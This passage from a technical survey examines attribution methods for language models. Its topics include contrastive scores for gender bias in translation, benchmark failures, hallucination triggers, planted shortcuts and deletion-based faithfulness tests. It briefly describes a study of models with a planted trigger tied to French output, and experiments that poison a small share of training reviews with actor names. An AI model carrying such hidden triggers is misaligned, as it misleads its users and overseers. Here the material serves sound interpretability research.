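With ablation and the ordinary target, "because" scores log(0.40/0.08) = 1.6 for "he" and "plumber" scores only 0.7, so an analyst looking for a stereotype would find a conjunction ranked first. With the contrastive target, "plumber" scores 1.8 and "because" scores 0, since replacing "because" divides both probabilities by five.

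*Inseq* (Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues, 2023), which presents an open-source library for attribution in text generation, includes a real translation that shows the same difficulty. A model translated "The teacher loses her job" into Dutch using "zijn" ("his"). The English word with the highest score for "zijn" was "her", at 0.21, while "teacher" scored 0.03. "Her" indicates that a possessive pronoun comes next, which supports both "zijn" and "haar" ("her"), but its gender should favour "haar". An ordinary attribution score combines these two effects, so the high score is not good evidence that "her" made the model choose the masculine pronoun.

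The alternative matters as much as the baseline does. Comparing "he" with "they" would give different scores from comparing "he" with "she".

### Forty-nine Turkish occupations

Turkish has a single pronoun, "o", for "he", "she" and "it", so a system that translates into English usually has to pick a gender. Sarti and colleagues put 49 occupations into the sentence "O bir ..." ("he or she is a ...") and had a model translate each sentence into English. The model used "she" in 5 of the 49 translations and never used a gender-neutral form.

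Those counts can be made without attribution. The researchers then tested whether attribution scores follow gender stereotypes. They scored the Turkish pronoun and the occupation with plain gradients, integrated gradients and gradients multiplied by the embedding. They ranked the 49 occupations by each score and compared the rankings with US statistics on the share of women in each occupation.

They measured agreement with Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of occupation pairs that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

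The first column of results below compares the scores for the pronoun the model chose with how far each occupation is from an even split between men and women. The second compares the difference between "she" and "he" with the percentage of women. Asterisks mark correlations that are significant at the 5 per cent level.

| Quantity used to rank the occupations | Chosen pronoun | "She" against "he" |
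|---|---|---|
| Probability of the English pronoun | 0.01 | −0.44* |
| Score of the occupation, plain gradient | 0.25* | 0.00 |
| Score of the occupation, gradient × embedding | 0.22* | −0.01 |
| Score of the occupation, integrated gradients | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Score of "o", plain gradient | −0.16 | 0.23* |
| Score of "o", gradient × embedding | −0.11 | 0.22* |
| Score of "o", integrated gradients | −0.08 | 0.11 |

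The strongest correlation, −0.44, is for the pronoun's probability rather than for any attribution score. Its sign fits the stereotype, since the probability rises less from "she" to "he" in occupations where more women work. About 72 per cent of all pairs of occupations are in the order that the statistics would predict. For the best attribution score, with a correlation of 0.25, the figure is about 62 per cent on its own comparison.

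The smaller correlations could be due to chance. With 49 items, two unrelated rankings have a correlation beyond ±0.19 about one time in twenty, and the table has 14 correlations. A strict correction for testing 14 correlations raises the threshold to about ±0.29, and only the −0.44 is beyond it.

Sarti and colleagues conclude that the strong correlation for the probability supports contrastive approaches to finding gender bias. It does support comparing the two pronouns, but it gives less support to attributing the difference to individual words. A stereotype should appear in the occupation's score, and for two of the three methods that score has no correlation with the share of women.

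The arithmetic may partly explain the result. The researchers reduced each word's vector of scores to its length, then subtracted the length for one pronoun from the length for the other. If the target is the plain probability and "he" and "she" share all of it, whatever raises one pronoun's probability lowers the other's by the same amount. The two gradients are then opposite vectors of equal length, so the difference between their lengths is zero, however much the occupation matters. Subtracting the vectors before taking the length, or keeping the signs, avoids the problem.

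Across the 49 sentences, the balance between "he" and "she" shifts with the occupation, in the direction of the stereotype. One sentence could not show this, because a model that turns "o bir doktor" into "he is a doctor" might write "he" for everyone. The set is also a real experiment, since the sentences differ only in the occupation. For such a template the probabilities alone are enough, as they would be for the 8,000 prompts about golf. Attribution is more useful in natural text, where nobody knows beforehand which word to change.

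### Pronouns that the model overlooked

In other sentences, an English pronoun that refers back to the occupation shows the person's gender, and the translation should match it. *A Tale of Pronouns* (Attanasio, Plaza del Arco and colleagues, 2023) compared the attribution scores in correct and incorrect translations of such sentences. When the translation had the wrong gender, the pronoun was not among the influential words, according to the summary in *What Triggers my Model?* (Hackenbuchner, Tezcan and Daems, 2025). This suggests that the model made little use of the pronoun in those cases.

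Yin and Neubig had found a related pattern in language models, which Hackenbuchner and colleagues also describe. When a model chose a pronoun of the wrong gender, names and pronouns of another gender elsewhere in the text tended to influence the choice.

Attanasio and colleagues used their finding to design a fix, adding a few example translations to the prompt, and the model's translations became fairer. This is good evidence that the fix works, but weaker evidence for the finding itself, because the examples could simply have made feminine nouns more likely regardless of the pronoun. One could test this by swapping "her" for "his" in each sentence, with and without the examples. If the examples lead the model to use the pronoun, the swap should change the gender of the translated noun more often when they are included.

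### Sixty sentences that leave gender open

Hackenbuchner and colleagues studied 60 English sentences with no such pronoun. Each came from natural text and was about one person, such as a writer or a consumer, whose gender the sentence leaves open. German usually requires a choice, such as "Berater" for a male adviser or "Beraterin" for a female one. The translation model they tested chose the masculine in 53 of the 60 sentences (88.3 per cent). In an earlier study, 20 people had read each sentence and given their impression of the person's gender, and in a third of the sentences the majority pictured a woman.

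For every translation, the researchers wrote a second version by hand with the other gender. They then used Inseq to score how much each English word contributed to the contrast between the two versions at the first token where they differ. That token can be the German article "der" or "die", but "die" can also introduce a plural or a feminine noun like "Person", so the contrast may include more than the person's gender.

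The 20 readers had also marked the words that shaped their impression, and the researchers compared these with the model's highest-scoring words. They took the top words that together made up 20 per cent of a sentence's total score. At least one reader had marked 83.3 per cent of these words. Other cut-offs of the same kind gave between 75.3 and 83.3 per cent, and taking only the top word gave 81.7 per cent, so the result doesn't depend much on the cut-off. The overlap fell to 68.3 per cent when only words marked by at least two readers counted.

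Hackenbuchner and colleagues conclude that people and the model respond largely to the same words. Overlap with human judgement measures plausibility, not faithfulness, and they say they don't claim to give a faithful explanation. But the overlap figure is hard to interpret even as a measure of plausibility, because the paper doesn't report how much overlap randomly chosen words would have.

That overlap could be high, since 20 people marked sentences of only about 20 words. Suppose 15 words remain after removing the articles and the noun for the person, and each reader has a 5 per cent chance of marking any given word, which averages less than one word per reader. Then 64 per cent of the words would have at least one mark, and so would 64 per cent of words picked at random. With an 8 per cent chance, the overlap would be 81 per cent. Real readers' marks cluster on the most telling words,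 which lowers these figures by an amount that can't be known without the data. Shuffling the scores among the words of each sentence and recomputing the overlap a thousand times would estimate the overlap expected by chance. A stricter test would shuffle only among nouns and verbs, because these made up about 60 per cent of the model's top words.

The overlap can also be high when a word pushed the model towards one gender and the readers towards the other. The researchers normalised the scores to add up to 1, which works only if none is negative, so the scores seem to show how much a word mattered but not which gender it favoured. The readers pictured a woman in 20 sentences and the model wrote the feminine in 7, so they disagreed about the gender in at least 13 sentences. A word such as "scotch", the top word in a sentence about a whisky maker and a consumer, could count towards the overlap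 whether or not the model and the readers chose the same gender.

Before the comparison, the researchers dropped several kinds of token, including the end-of-sentence marker, although it was among the highest-scoring tokens. They wanted to study content words, and readers could not have marked a token they couldn't see. But dropping it affects what we can conclude about the model. A model that writes the masculine 53 times out of 60 may be following a default that doesn't depend on any particular word, and attribution could assign the influence of that default to a token that appears in every sentence. The researchers also left out the noun for the person, which the Turkish sentences suggest may matter a great deal.

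Testing whether "scotch" made the masculine more likely would require replacing it, perhaps with "soap", and measuring the contrast again. Doing the same with a low-scoring word in each of the 60 sentences would show whether the scores identify the words that affect the contrast.

### Wrong answers on standard tests

Mistakes also suit the contrastive approach, because a wrong answer has a natural alternative. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (April 2026), Tan, Zhang and colleagues applied it to failures on four widely used tests. IFEval checks whether a model follows instructions, MATH has mathematics problems, EvalPlus has programming tasks, and GAIA2 has long tasks with tools, with inputs averaging more than 12,000 tokens. The researchers collected 926 failures from small open models, using models with 0.6 billion parameters for the first three tests and 4 billion for GAIA2.

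Each failure went through the same steps:

1. Four large language models each proposed the first token at which the answer went wrong, and people checked the proposals on which at least two agreed.
2. The researchers looked for an alternative token that would have put the answer back on the right track. They required that the answer recover once this token replaced the wrong one.
3. They kept the case only if the wrong token's logit was at least 1 higher than the alternative's, which means that the model preferred it by about 2.7 to 1 or more.
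4. They scored every input token for its contribution to that difference.

They computed the scores with layer-wise relevance propagation. This method starts with the logit difference at the output and passes it back through the network to the input tokens, dividing it at every layer among the values that produced it. It takes a single backward pass, so it is practical for very long inputs. A positive score means the token supported the wrong output, and a negative score means it supported the alternative.

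The researchers excluded most failures during selection, keeping 17 per cent for GAIA2, about 20 per cent for IFEval and EvalPlus, and 41 per cent for MATH. For IFEval and GAIA2, most exclusions came at the second step, which removed about two thirds of the failures because no single token would have corrected the answer. The findings therefore apply to mistakes that depend on one token, not to those that build up over several steps. The number of cases is also uncertain. The percentages imply about 145 for the three tests other than GAIA2, but an appendix described as covering all clean cases from those tests gives a total of 57.

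One IFEval prompt asks for a travel plan in Shakespearean style without any commas. The smaller model wrote "In the land of thy golden halls" and then a comma, where " and" would have followed the instruction. The word "commas" in the prompt did nothing to favour " and" in that model's scores. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the same word had a clearly negative score, so it counted against the comma. Tan and colleagues call the smaller model's mistake underweighting a relevant token, and found it was the most common pattern on all four tests. The second pattern is overweighting an irrelevant token. In a programming task, for example, an earlier "(a" in the code pushed the model towards writing "(a" again where it needed "(min".

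The first pattern comes close to restating the failure. If the word "commas" had counted strongly enough against the comma, the model wouldn't have written one. The score adds information when the failure has several possible causes. For instance, it can show that the instruction did count against the comma but an earlier phrase outweighed it.

For 23 of the 57 cases, or 40 per cent, the input scores gave no clue to the mistake. The researchers then built an attribution graph, here a map of estimated influences among the model's internal states, which explained some of these cases. They describe the share still unexplained as substantial only for MATH. The appendix allows a rough estimate of that share, because two annotators labelled the type of mistake only in cases they counted as explained. In the first round they labelled 18 of 21 cases for IFEval, 12 of 19 for EvalPlus and 5 of 16 for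 MATH, and in a later round they labelled 24 of 34 for EvalPlus. In these small samples, about two thirds of the mathematics failures and a third of the programming failures were not explained by either method.

One mathematics problem shows why. The model had to continue the decimal expansion of 1.0175 to the power of 20 after "1.4", and it ranked the digit 0 above the correct 1. No word in the prompt favours either digit. The mistake is in the calculation, which a list of influential input words can't show.

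Deciding whether a set of scores explains a mistake also takes judgement. At first, the two annotators agreed on this in 71 per cent of the IFEval cases and in about half of the others. They agreed on the type of mistake in 39 to 58 per cent of cases. After they discussed their definitions, agreement on the two questions rose to 88 and 83 per cent, though the paper reports this only for EvalPlus. Someone without such training may well interpret the coloured words differently.

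The researchers also intervened on the text of 60 failures, masking the highest-scoring tokens one after another until the wrong token was no longer the model's top prediction. This took 1.7 tokens on average and always succeeded. With plain gradients, it took 3.7 tokens and succeeded in 96.7 per cent of cases. So the scores find tokens on which the wrong output depends, and do so better than gradients. But the test only checks whether the wrong token loses its top position, not whether the right one replaces it. The paper also gives no figure for masking random tokens, which can disturb a prediction too.

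As in the translation study, the researchers set aside special tokens, here because the marker at the start of the text often has a very large score. In at least one mathematics case, setting that marker aside would have hidden the main finding, which was that the attribution graph traced the model's preference mostly to the marker and hardly at all to the reasoning in the text.

Tan and colleagues also ran larger models on the IFEval failures of the smallest one. The larger models corrected most of them, and the scores of the instruction words moved from slightly favouring the wrong token to favouring the right one. They treat this as evidence of genuine improvement, but some of the change follows from how the cases were selected. The smallest model got all of them wrong, so almost any other model would do better, and when the preference reverses, the scores as a whole have to move with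 it. It is more informative that in the corrected cases the instruction, the task description and the answer so far all came to favour the right token, while in the uncorrected cases the scores hardly differed between models.

### Invented facts and the words that trigger them

The studies so far score words in unaltered texts or change one part of a text. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (Sun, Gai and colleagues, 2025) instead looks for the part of a prompt that makes a model repeat a hallucination, or false statement, when the rest of the prompt is different.

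In one example from Sun and colleagues, the prompt describes a successful singer born in New York, and the model must complete a name that begins with "El". Elvis Crespo would fit. If the prompt also mentions that the singer never watched *The Lion King*, the model becomes more likely to write "Elton John", who composed songs for the film but wasn't born in New York. The suspected trigger is the combination of "Lion", "King" and "El", which are spread across the prompt. Sun and colleagues call this a subsequence, a series of words that must appear in order but may have other words between them.

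They define the association between a subsequence *s* of the input and a piece of text *o* in the output as

$$\Psi(o,s)=\log\frac{P(o\text{ in the output}\mid s\text{ in the input})}{P(o\text{ in the output})}$$

If "Elton John" appeared in one output in a thousand overall, but in one in fifty when the input contained "Lion ... King ... El", the association would be log 20, or about 3. Because the formula averages over all the inputs that contain the subsequence, it measures a learned association, even though it looks like an attribution score.

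Computing it exactly would require every possible input, so the researchers approximate it in two steps. First they make 512 variants of the prompt by replacing random tokens with others that have similar embeddings, so that "Raymond" may become "Robert" and "years" may become "weeks". Then they search for the subsequence most strongly associated with the false statement. A 20-token prompt has more than a million subsequences, so instead of trying them all, they start with single tokens, keep the 20 best, extend each by one token, keep the 20 best again, and so on.

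The random replacements help separate the effect of "Lion King" from that of the words around it. In ordinary text, "Lion King" tends to appear near other words about films and musicals, and any of these could be responsible for "Elton John". Replacing the other words at random weakens this correlation and makes the procedure more like a randomised experiment.

The researchers tested the method on seven sets of prompts that lead models to invent things like software packages, scientific references and biographical details, and whose answers a program can check. For each false statement, they kept the half of the prompt's tokens that a method had picked out and replaced the rest in four ways: with random tokens, with guesses from BERT, an older language model, and with text from two kinds of request to OpenAI's chat models. They then measured how often the model repeated the false statement.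 The table gives the average percentages over the seven sets. Attention weights are numbers inside the model that control how much each token draws on the others.

| How the tokens were chosen | Llama, 70 billion parameters | Olmo, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Subsequence search | 46.5 | 42.5 |
| Attention weights | 19.8 | 24.0 |
| Gradient-based Shapley approximation | 19.2 | 27.5 |
| LIME | 15.9 | 19.1 |

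Sun and colleagues report that their subsequence search does more than twice as well as the next best method. That is true for Llama, but for Olmo the ratio is about 1.5. The gap also varies with the subject. For biographical details, Olmo repeated its false statement in 17.3 per cent of the new texts with the subsequence search and in 1.0 per cent with the best attribution method. For yes-or-no questions about prime numbers, the figures were 29.4 and 25.3 per cent.

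The comparison favours the new method, because its search looks for what the test measures, which is whether the invention recurs when the surrounding text changes. The attribution methods score words for their role in the original prompt, and those scores may be right. The table shows that the top-scoring half of one prompt often misses the words that would produce the same invention elsewhere. The main comparison doesn't include a randomly chosen half of the prompt, so it is unclear how much better than chance the attribution methods did.

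When asked to summarise a scientific paper from its web link, GPT-4o instead described the famous paper that introduced the Adam training algorithm. The search picked out the name of the preprint site and a few digits of the paper's number in the link. The researchers then put a similar link after gibberish and, in another test, after a sentence about a cat jumping over the moon. The model named the Adam paper both times. This repetition in unrelated texts shows that the link is enough by itself to produce the answer, whereas a single attribution could only have suggested that the link mattered.

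The paper also offers a theory of how hallucinations arise. If the subsequences of a prompt occur independently of one another, the log probability of a false statement given the prompt equals its overall log probability plus the sum of its associations with those subsequences. This resembles completeness, with the average input as the baseline. A hallucination then occurs when the false answer's associations add up to more than the true answer's, which is again a contrast between two outputs. But the independence assumption can't hold exactly, because any prompt that contains "Lion ... King" also contains "Lion" and "King". The sum is best treated as an illustration of how hallucinations might arise, and the experiments don't depend on it.

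Finally, Sun and colleagues compared the triggers with training data, which is possible for Olmo because its developers published the text they trained it on. In a corpus of about 400 million documents, the researchers counted those that contain a trigger and calculated what share also contain the false statement after it. This share had a correlation of 0.72 with how often the trigger brought back the false statement in the model, so it accounts for about half of the variation in how often that happened. This strongly supports the view that many invented facts follow patterns in the training text.

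Individual cases remain in some doubt because a document in this corpus can run to 4,096 tokens and a subsequence may be scattered across it, so some of the counted documents will contain the trigger and the false statement without connecting them. The correlation also combines several subjects, and part of it may come from differences between them, such as numbers recurring more easily than biographical details. Changing the prompt can show that "Lion King" makes the model more likely to write "Elton John", but not which documents it learned this from. To establish that, someone would have to retrain the model without those documents and check whether the association weakened.

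## Controlled tests: planted associations, deleted words and scrambled models

Retraining also lets researchers test the attribution methods themselves. In an ordinary model, nobody knows for certain which words an output depends on, so researchers have no known answer to check the scores against. If they add an association to the training data and confirm that the model has learned it, they can check the scores for that association. Without planting an association, they can also delete the highest-scoring words and measure how the output changes, or scramble the model's weights and see whether the scores change.

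### Planting a shortcut

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, built an answer key of this kind for text classifiers. They begin with a film review in which four common methods disagree about the word "eastwood". One method gives it the highest score in the review, two give it the lowest, and the fourth, integrated gradients, puts it in the middle. A developer who suspects the model links certain names with praise couldn't tell whether this review supports the suspicion.

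The researchers planted shortcuts, which are rules that a model picks up from its training data and that fail on slightly different data. Real models learn them too. For example, some classifiers of film reviews look for a rating such as "3 out of 10" and largely ignore the rest of the text. The test has six steps:

1. Choose a shortcut. In the simplest one, the invented token "#0" stands for one label and "#1" for the other.
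2. Copy examples from a real dataset, insert the tokens at random positions, and set each label by the shortcut, whatever the text says. Adding these copies makes the dataset 20 per cent larger.
3. Train one model on the mixed data and another of the same design on the original data.
4. Give both models new examples that all contain the shortcut.
5. Score every token in these examples with each attribution method.
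6. Count how often the shortcut tokens come out on top.

The fourth step shows that models trained on the mixed data use the planted tokens, as the answer key assumes. Nothing else in the new examples predicts the label, yet these models labelled at least 99.7 per cent of them correctly. Models trained on the original data got 50 per cent, the same as guessing. Training on the mixed data lowered accuracy on ordinary texts by no more than 0.6 percentage points on average, so a standard test would not have revealed the shortcut.

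Bastings and colleagues also planted two harder shortcuts. In "token in context", the tokens "#0" and "#1" determine the label only if another special token is present. In "ordered pair", both tokens are present and their order determines the label. For both shortcuts, they also put single special tokens into some ordinary examples without changing the labels, so a token on its own does not predict the label.

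The tests used BERT and an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time. The table gives the percentage of shortcut tokens that each method ranked at the top, meaning first for the single-token shortcut and in the first two for the others. The percentages are averaged here over three datasets: short film reviews, long film reviews, and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or harmless.

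| Method | LSTM: single token | LSTM: in context | LSTM: ordered pair | BERT: single token | BERT: in context | BERT: ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | 77 | 51 | 53 | 99 | 95 | 99 |
| Gradient × embedding | 100 | 60 | 87 | 43 | 45 | 43 |
| Integrated gradients | 100 | 76 | 76 | 80 | 57 | 60 |
| LIME | 100 | 78 | 77 | 99 | 75 | 75 |

How the methods rank depends on the model and the type of shortcut. Gradient length works worst on the LSTM and best on BERT, where LIME matches it only on the single-token shortcut. Gradient × embedding always finds the single token in the LSTM, but its average falls to 60 per cent when the token counts only in a certain context, and to 35 per cent on long reviews.

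Small changes in settings affect the results just as much. For BERT, averaging the components of a token's gradient vector instead of taking the vector's length cut the success rate from nearly 100 per cent to between 34 and 46 per cent. Integrated gradients found the single token in 29 per cent of the short reviews when the baseline was a vector of zeros, which Sundararajan and colleagues defended, and in 71 per cent when it was BERT's mask token. Using 1,000 steps instead of 100 hardly helped.

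Scores near 50 per cent for the two-token shortcuts need careful interpretation. A method scores exactly 50 if it always finds one token and always misses the other, which may not be a mistake. In the "token in context" case, swapping "#0" for "#1" reverses the label, whereas removing the other token switches the rule off, so the model relies on the review's text instead. A method that explains the choice between two labels could reasonably rank "#0" much higher than the other token, but the answer key treats both as equally important.

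The results come from a single training run of each model. The model also saw the planted tokens only in this experiment, and their rule has no exceptions. An association between "lawyer" and "golf" would be weaker and involve words with many other uses.

### Actor names in film reviews

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, planted a more realistic association. They chose two actors and edited film reviews so that one appeared only in positive reviews and the other only in negative ones. They then trained GPT-2, a generative model, to classify the reviews. They prompted it to answer "A" (negative) or "B" (positive) and compared only the logits of those two tokens.

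The planted names appeared in only 0.3 per cent of the training reviews, or about 72 reviews, but the model relied on them heavily. Replacing the original actor with the "bad" one lowered its accuracy on positive reviews from 84 to 54 per cent, and substituting the "good" one lowered its accuracy on negative reviews from 70 to 33 per cent. When the names appeared in 1 per cent of the training reviews, the model misclassified every review that had a misleading name. Reviews with the opposite label weakened the association but didn't remove it. When the names appeared in 0.1 per cent of reviews and one in five of these had the opposite label, accuracy still dropped by 4 points.

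To test attribution, the researchers ran each of 1,000 positive reviews twice, once with the "bad" actor's name and once with a random neutral name. A useful method should give the planted name higher scores. They measured this with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen planted name outscores a randomly chosen neutral one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

LIME did better than integrated gradients on this measure. The researchers' new method, head-based token attribution, did about as well as LIME and left a wider gap between the two groups of scores. It finds the attention heads (parts of the model that move information between tokens) whose output favours one label, and traces that output back to the words it came from. It takes one run of the model, compared with 3,000 for LIME. When the researchers switched these heads off, misleading names lowered accuracy by an average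 of 6 points instead of 30, which is good evidence that the heads produce most of the shortcut's effect.

The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because Eshuijs and colleagues designed it after studying how the same model handles the same shortcut. The test is also easier than finding an unknown shortcut, because it compares names with other names, so the analyst already knows where to look. In an unfamiliar model, the analyst would see scores for every word in a review and have to notice that one actor's name was suspicious.

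Two papers from autumn 2026 use known signals in language models but score internal features instead of words in the prompt. These features come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits a model's internal state into parts that are easier to interpret. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) uses pairs of texts that differ in one known way. Attribution located inserted sentiment with an AUROC of 0.79, but its AUROC for deleted sentiment was 0.52, close to chance. Attribution to words probably has the same weakness, because a word missing from the prompt receives no score.

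The models in *LLM Forensics* (2026) contain a planted trigger linked to French output. Some internal features had high attribution scores because they helped the model produce French, but changing them didn't control the trigger. A feature can therefore score highly because it helps carry out a behaviour, even if it doesn't determine whether the behaviour occurs.

Bastings and colleagues' design would also work for free text. A researcher could train a model on invented biographies in which residents of one made-up town usually play golf. If naming the town then raised the model's probability of "golf" in new sentences, the researcher could check whether each attribution method ranks the town above the person's name and occupation.

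### Shortcuts that the analyst doesn't know about

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied the harder case where the analyst doesn't know what to look for. Their experiments use image classifiers. In one experiment, the model estimates a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, and the researchers added a hospital's tag to every training image of a child before puberty. Other models learned to rely on a striped pattern or a blurred background.

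The researchers call a model "spurious" if adding the signal to an image from another class makes the model choose the planted class more than 85 per cent of the time. A "normal" model does so less than 10 per cent of the time. Each method produced a map of the important pixels, which the researchers compared with an ideal map that highlights only the planted signal. Their similarity measure is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

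For the hospital tag, the maps from spurious models were moderately or very similar to the ideal one, so the methods can confirm a visible shortcut that the analyst already suspects. They were much less reliable for the blurred background. But the maps also highlighted the tag in models that ignore it. These are the results for integrated gradients:

| Similarity to a map of the tag alone | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dog breeds |
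|---|---|---|---|
| Model that relies on the tag | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Model that ignores the tag | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.77 |

For dog breeds, the two values are almost the same, so an analyst who saw only one model's map could not tell whether the highlighted tag affected that model's output. The usual demonstration of an attribution method is a map that highlights a suspicious part of the input. Such a map is therefore weak evidence unless it is compared with one from a model that doesn't have the association.

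The researchers also compared maps from spurious and normal models on images without the tag, which may be all that an unsuspecting analyst has. They concluded that the maps would not reveal the shortcut. For integrated gradients, the similarity was between 0.35 and 0.39, which is weak on their own scale, so the maps did differ. But it is unclear whether the shortcut caused the difference, because two normal models trained separately might differ just as much. An analyst with only one model would also have nothing to compare it with.

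Finally, 200 people used explanations to judge whether a classifier of dog breeds was ready for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Among participants who hadn't been warned about possible shortcuts, the median rating of the flawed models was 4 without an explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. The explanation made people more hesitant but didn't lead them to reject the model. Among participants who had been warned, the median was still 3 with SmoothGrad and fell to 2 only with a method that tests for concepts named in advance.

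*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) more optimistically suggests that some explanations may detect unknown shortcuts, and proposes a measure for comparing types of explanation when the shortcut is unknown. For visible signals, Adebayo and colleagues recommend computing attribution scores on inputs that contain the suspected signal, for the output it is thought to favour. In the golf example, someone would first have to suspect that lawyers matter, then compute scores for "golf" on prompts that mention a lawyer.

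### Deleting the highest-scoring words

Planted associations require training a new model. Deletion tests work on any model, and they start from a simple idea: if the scores are faithful, removing the highest-scoring words should change the output a great deal, and keeping only those words should change it very little. Let *x* be the text, *r* the words with the highest scores, and *p* the model's probability for its original answer. The two standard measures are

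$$\text{Comprehensiveness}=p(x)-p(x\text{ without }r)$$

$$\text{Sufficiency}=p(x)-p(r\text{ alone})$$

A good set of words has high comprehensiveness and, in this form, low sufficiency. Suppose a model classifies the review "The plot was slow but the acting was superb", and two methods each pick the two words they consider most important (the numbers are invented):

| | Method A: "acting", "superb" | Method B: "plot", "slow" |
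|---|---|---|
| Probability of "positive", full review | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Without the two words | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| With only the two words | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| Comprehensiveness | 0.60 | −0.05 |
| Sufficiency | 0.05 | 0.70 |

Method A does better on both measures. The two measures can also conflict, as the toy rules about the Florida lawyer show. Under the "or" rule, "lawyer" alone is enough for golf, so its sufficiency is 0, the best possible value. Its comprehensiveness, which equals its ablation score, is also 0, but that is a poor result. Under the "and" rule, both values are 1, which is poor for sufficiency and good for comprehensiveness. This supports Nguyen's view that no single standard can evaluate every attribution, because the test has to match the question the scores are used to answer.

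A more basic problem is that deletion produces sentences that rarely appear in training data, such as "The plot was slow but the was". The model's output on such out-of-distribution input may change because the praise is missing or because the sentence is broken, and the test can't separate the two causes. If removing any two words from the review lowered the probability by 0.2 just by breaking the grammar, a third of method A's comprehensiveness would be unrelated to which words it chose.

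Comparing each method with random deletions removes only some of this effect, because deleting some words does more damage than deleting others. A method that picks verbs and other words that a sentence's grammar depends on will seem more faithful than one that picks adverbs.

### When more text survives

One response is to make the deletions less abrupt. Zhao and Shan proposed "soft" versions of both measures in 2024, and *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) explains how they work. Each word's score must lie between 0 and 1 and is used as the probability of keeping that word. A word with a score of 0.8 stays in about four out of five trials. In the others, the program replaces its embedding with zeros.

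The test then compares the model's probabilities for the next token before and after the change. It uses the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. Let Δ₀ be the distance when the program blanks every word, Δ_keep the distance when it keeps words according to their scores, and Δ_drop the distance when it drops them according to their scores:

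$$\text{Soft sufficiency}=\frac{\max(0,\;\Delta_0-\Delta_{\text{keep}})}{\Delta_0}\qquad\text{Soft comprehensiveness}=\frac{\Delta_{\text{drop}}}{\Delta_0}$$

In these versions, a higher score is better for both. They may not solve the original problem, because each trial still replaces whole words with rows of zeros, which the model has not encountered before. Huang and Chan acknowledge that the altered inputs may still differ from natural text.

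They also found a different flaw. A method whose scores are higher on average keeps more words, and a model that can read more of the text naturally gives an answer closer to the original one. The method then seems more faithful even if it has ranked the words badly. These are some of their results for long film reviews with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model:

| Method | Average number of words kept | Soft sufficiency |
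|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 17 | 0.052 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Plain gradient | 21 | 0.087 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 |

Random scores came second, behind only Grad-ELLM, which Huang and Chan developed themselves and which also keeps many words. Since random scores ranked above integrated gradients, this faithfulness metric mostly measures something other than faithfulness.

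Their correction makes every method keep the same share of the text, π. It raises all of a method's scores to a power α, chosen so that their average equals π:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}s_i^{\alpha}=\pi$$

Here *m* is the number of words and *s*ᵢ is the score of word *i*. In a four-word text, one method might give scores of 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and another 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6. The averages are 0.3 and 0.7, so the second method would keep more than twice as much text. If π is 0.3, the first method's scores stay the same. The second method's scores must be raised to a power of about 3.85, which turns them into 0.67, 0.25, 0.14 and 0.14. Their order doesn't change, but both methods now keep 1.2 words on average. Huang and Chan repeat this for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and average the results.

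With the correction, random scores rank last on sufficiency for both models tested, Llama and the 7-billion-parameter Mistral, which is a sign that the correction works. The comprehensiveness results are less reassuring, because random scores still beat three of the eight methods on one model and two on the other. Grad-ELLM has the best average for both models, but on one of them its lead over random scores is small, at 0.520 against 0.499.

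On short film reviews with Llama, the methods beat random scores only when the test kept more than about half of the text, or removed that much in the case of comprehensiveness. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the model needs a lot of context for the task or the methods put the top words in the wrong order. Either way, a short list of highlighted words did not capture what the model needed to give its answer.

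Blanking a word also makes the model redistribute its attention among the remaining words, so the change in the output combines the loss of the word with the model's adjustment to that loss. Huang and Chan therefore describe another version that holds the attention weights at their original values, so that mainly the content of the blanked words is missing.

### A model that learned to read text with gaps

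Whether the out-of-distribution objection applies depends on how the model was trained. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) propose changing the training so that deletion becomes a fair test. Their model, Steerling-8B, is a masked diffusion model, trained to predict tokens that have been replaced at random with a mask. The share of tokens masked is set separately for each text and can be anywhere from 0 to 100 per cent. Text with gaps is therefore ordinary input for this model, and it has learned to treat a mask as meaning that the token in that position is unknown.

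This would give text the neutral baseline it otherwise lacks, but it wouldn't settle what a score means. A model that has learned to fill gaps will infer missing words from the surrounding ones, much as one version of Shapley values draws absent features to fit those present. If "FL" stays in the prompt, masking "Palm Coast" may therefore change the output little, even if the model strongly links Florida with golf.

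BERT also learned from masked text, but the mask didn't appear when Bastings and colleagues trained it further to classify reviews. The "unknown" token did appear in that later training, and in several of their tests LIME found the planted tokens more often when it replaced words with that token than with the mask. On short reviews with the "token in context" shortcut, the success rates were 88 per cent with the unknown token and 62 per cent with the mask. The researchers suggest that the difference in training is the reason. If so, developers who want deletion to remain a fair test would also need to keep masking text in every later stage of training.

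The approach can't help with models that already exist, and it may reduce performance. Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling-8B comes within about 10 per cent of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of masking, because the design includes other features meant to make the model interpretable.

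### Scrambling the model

Some tests check only that the scores depend on what the model has learned, which is a weaker requirement than faithfulness. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two such tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* and applied them to image classifiers.

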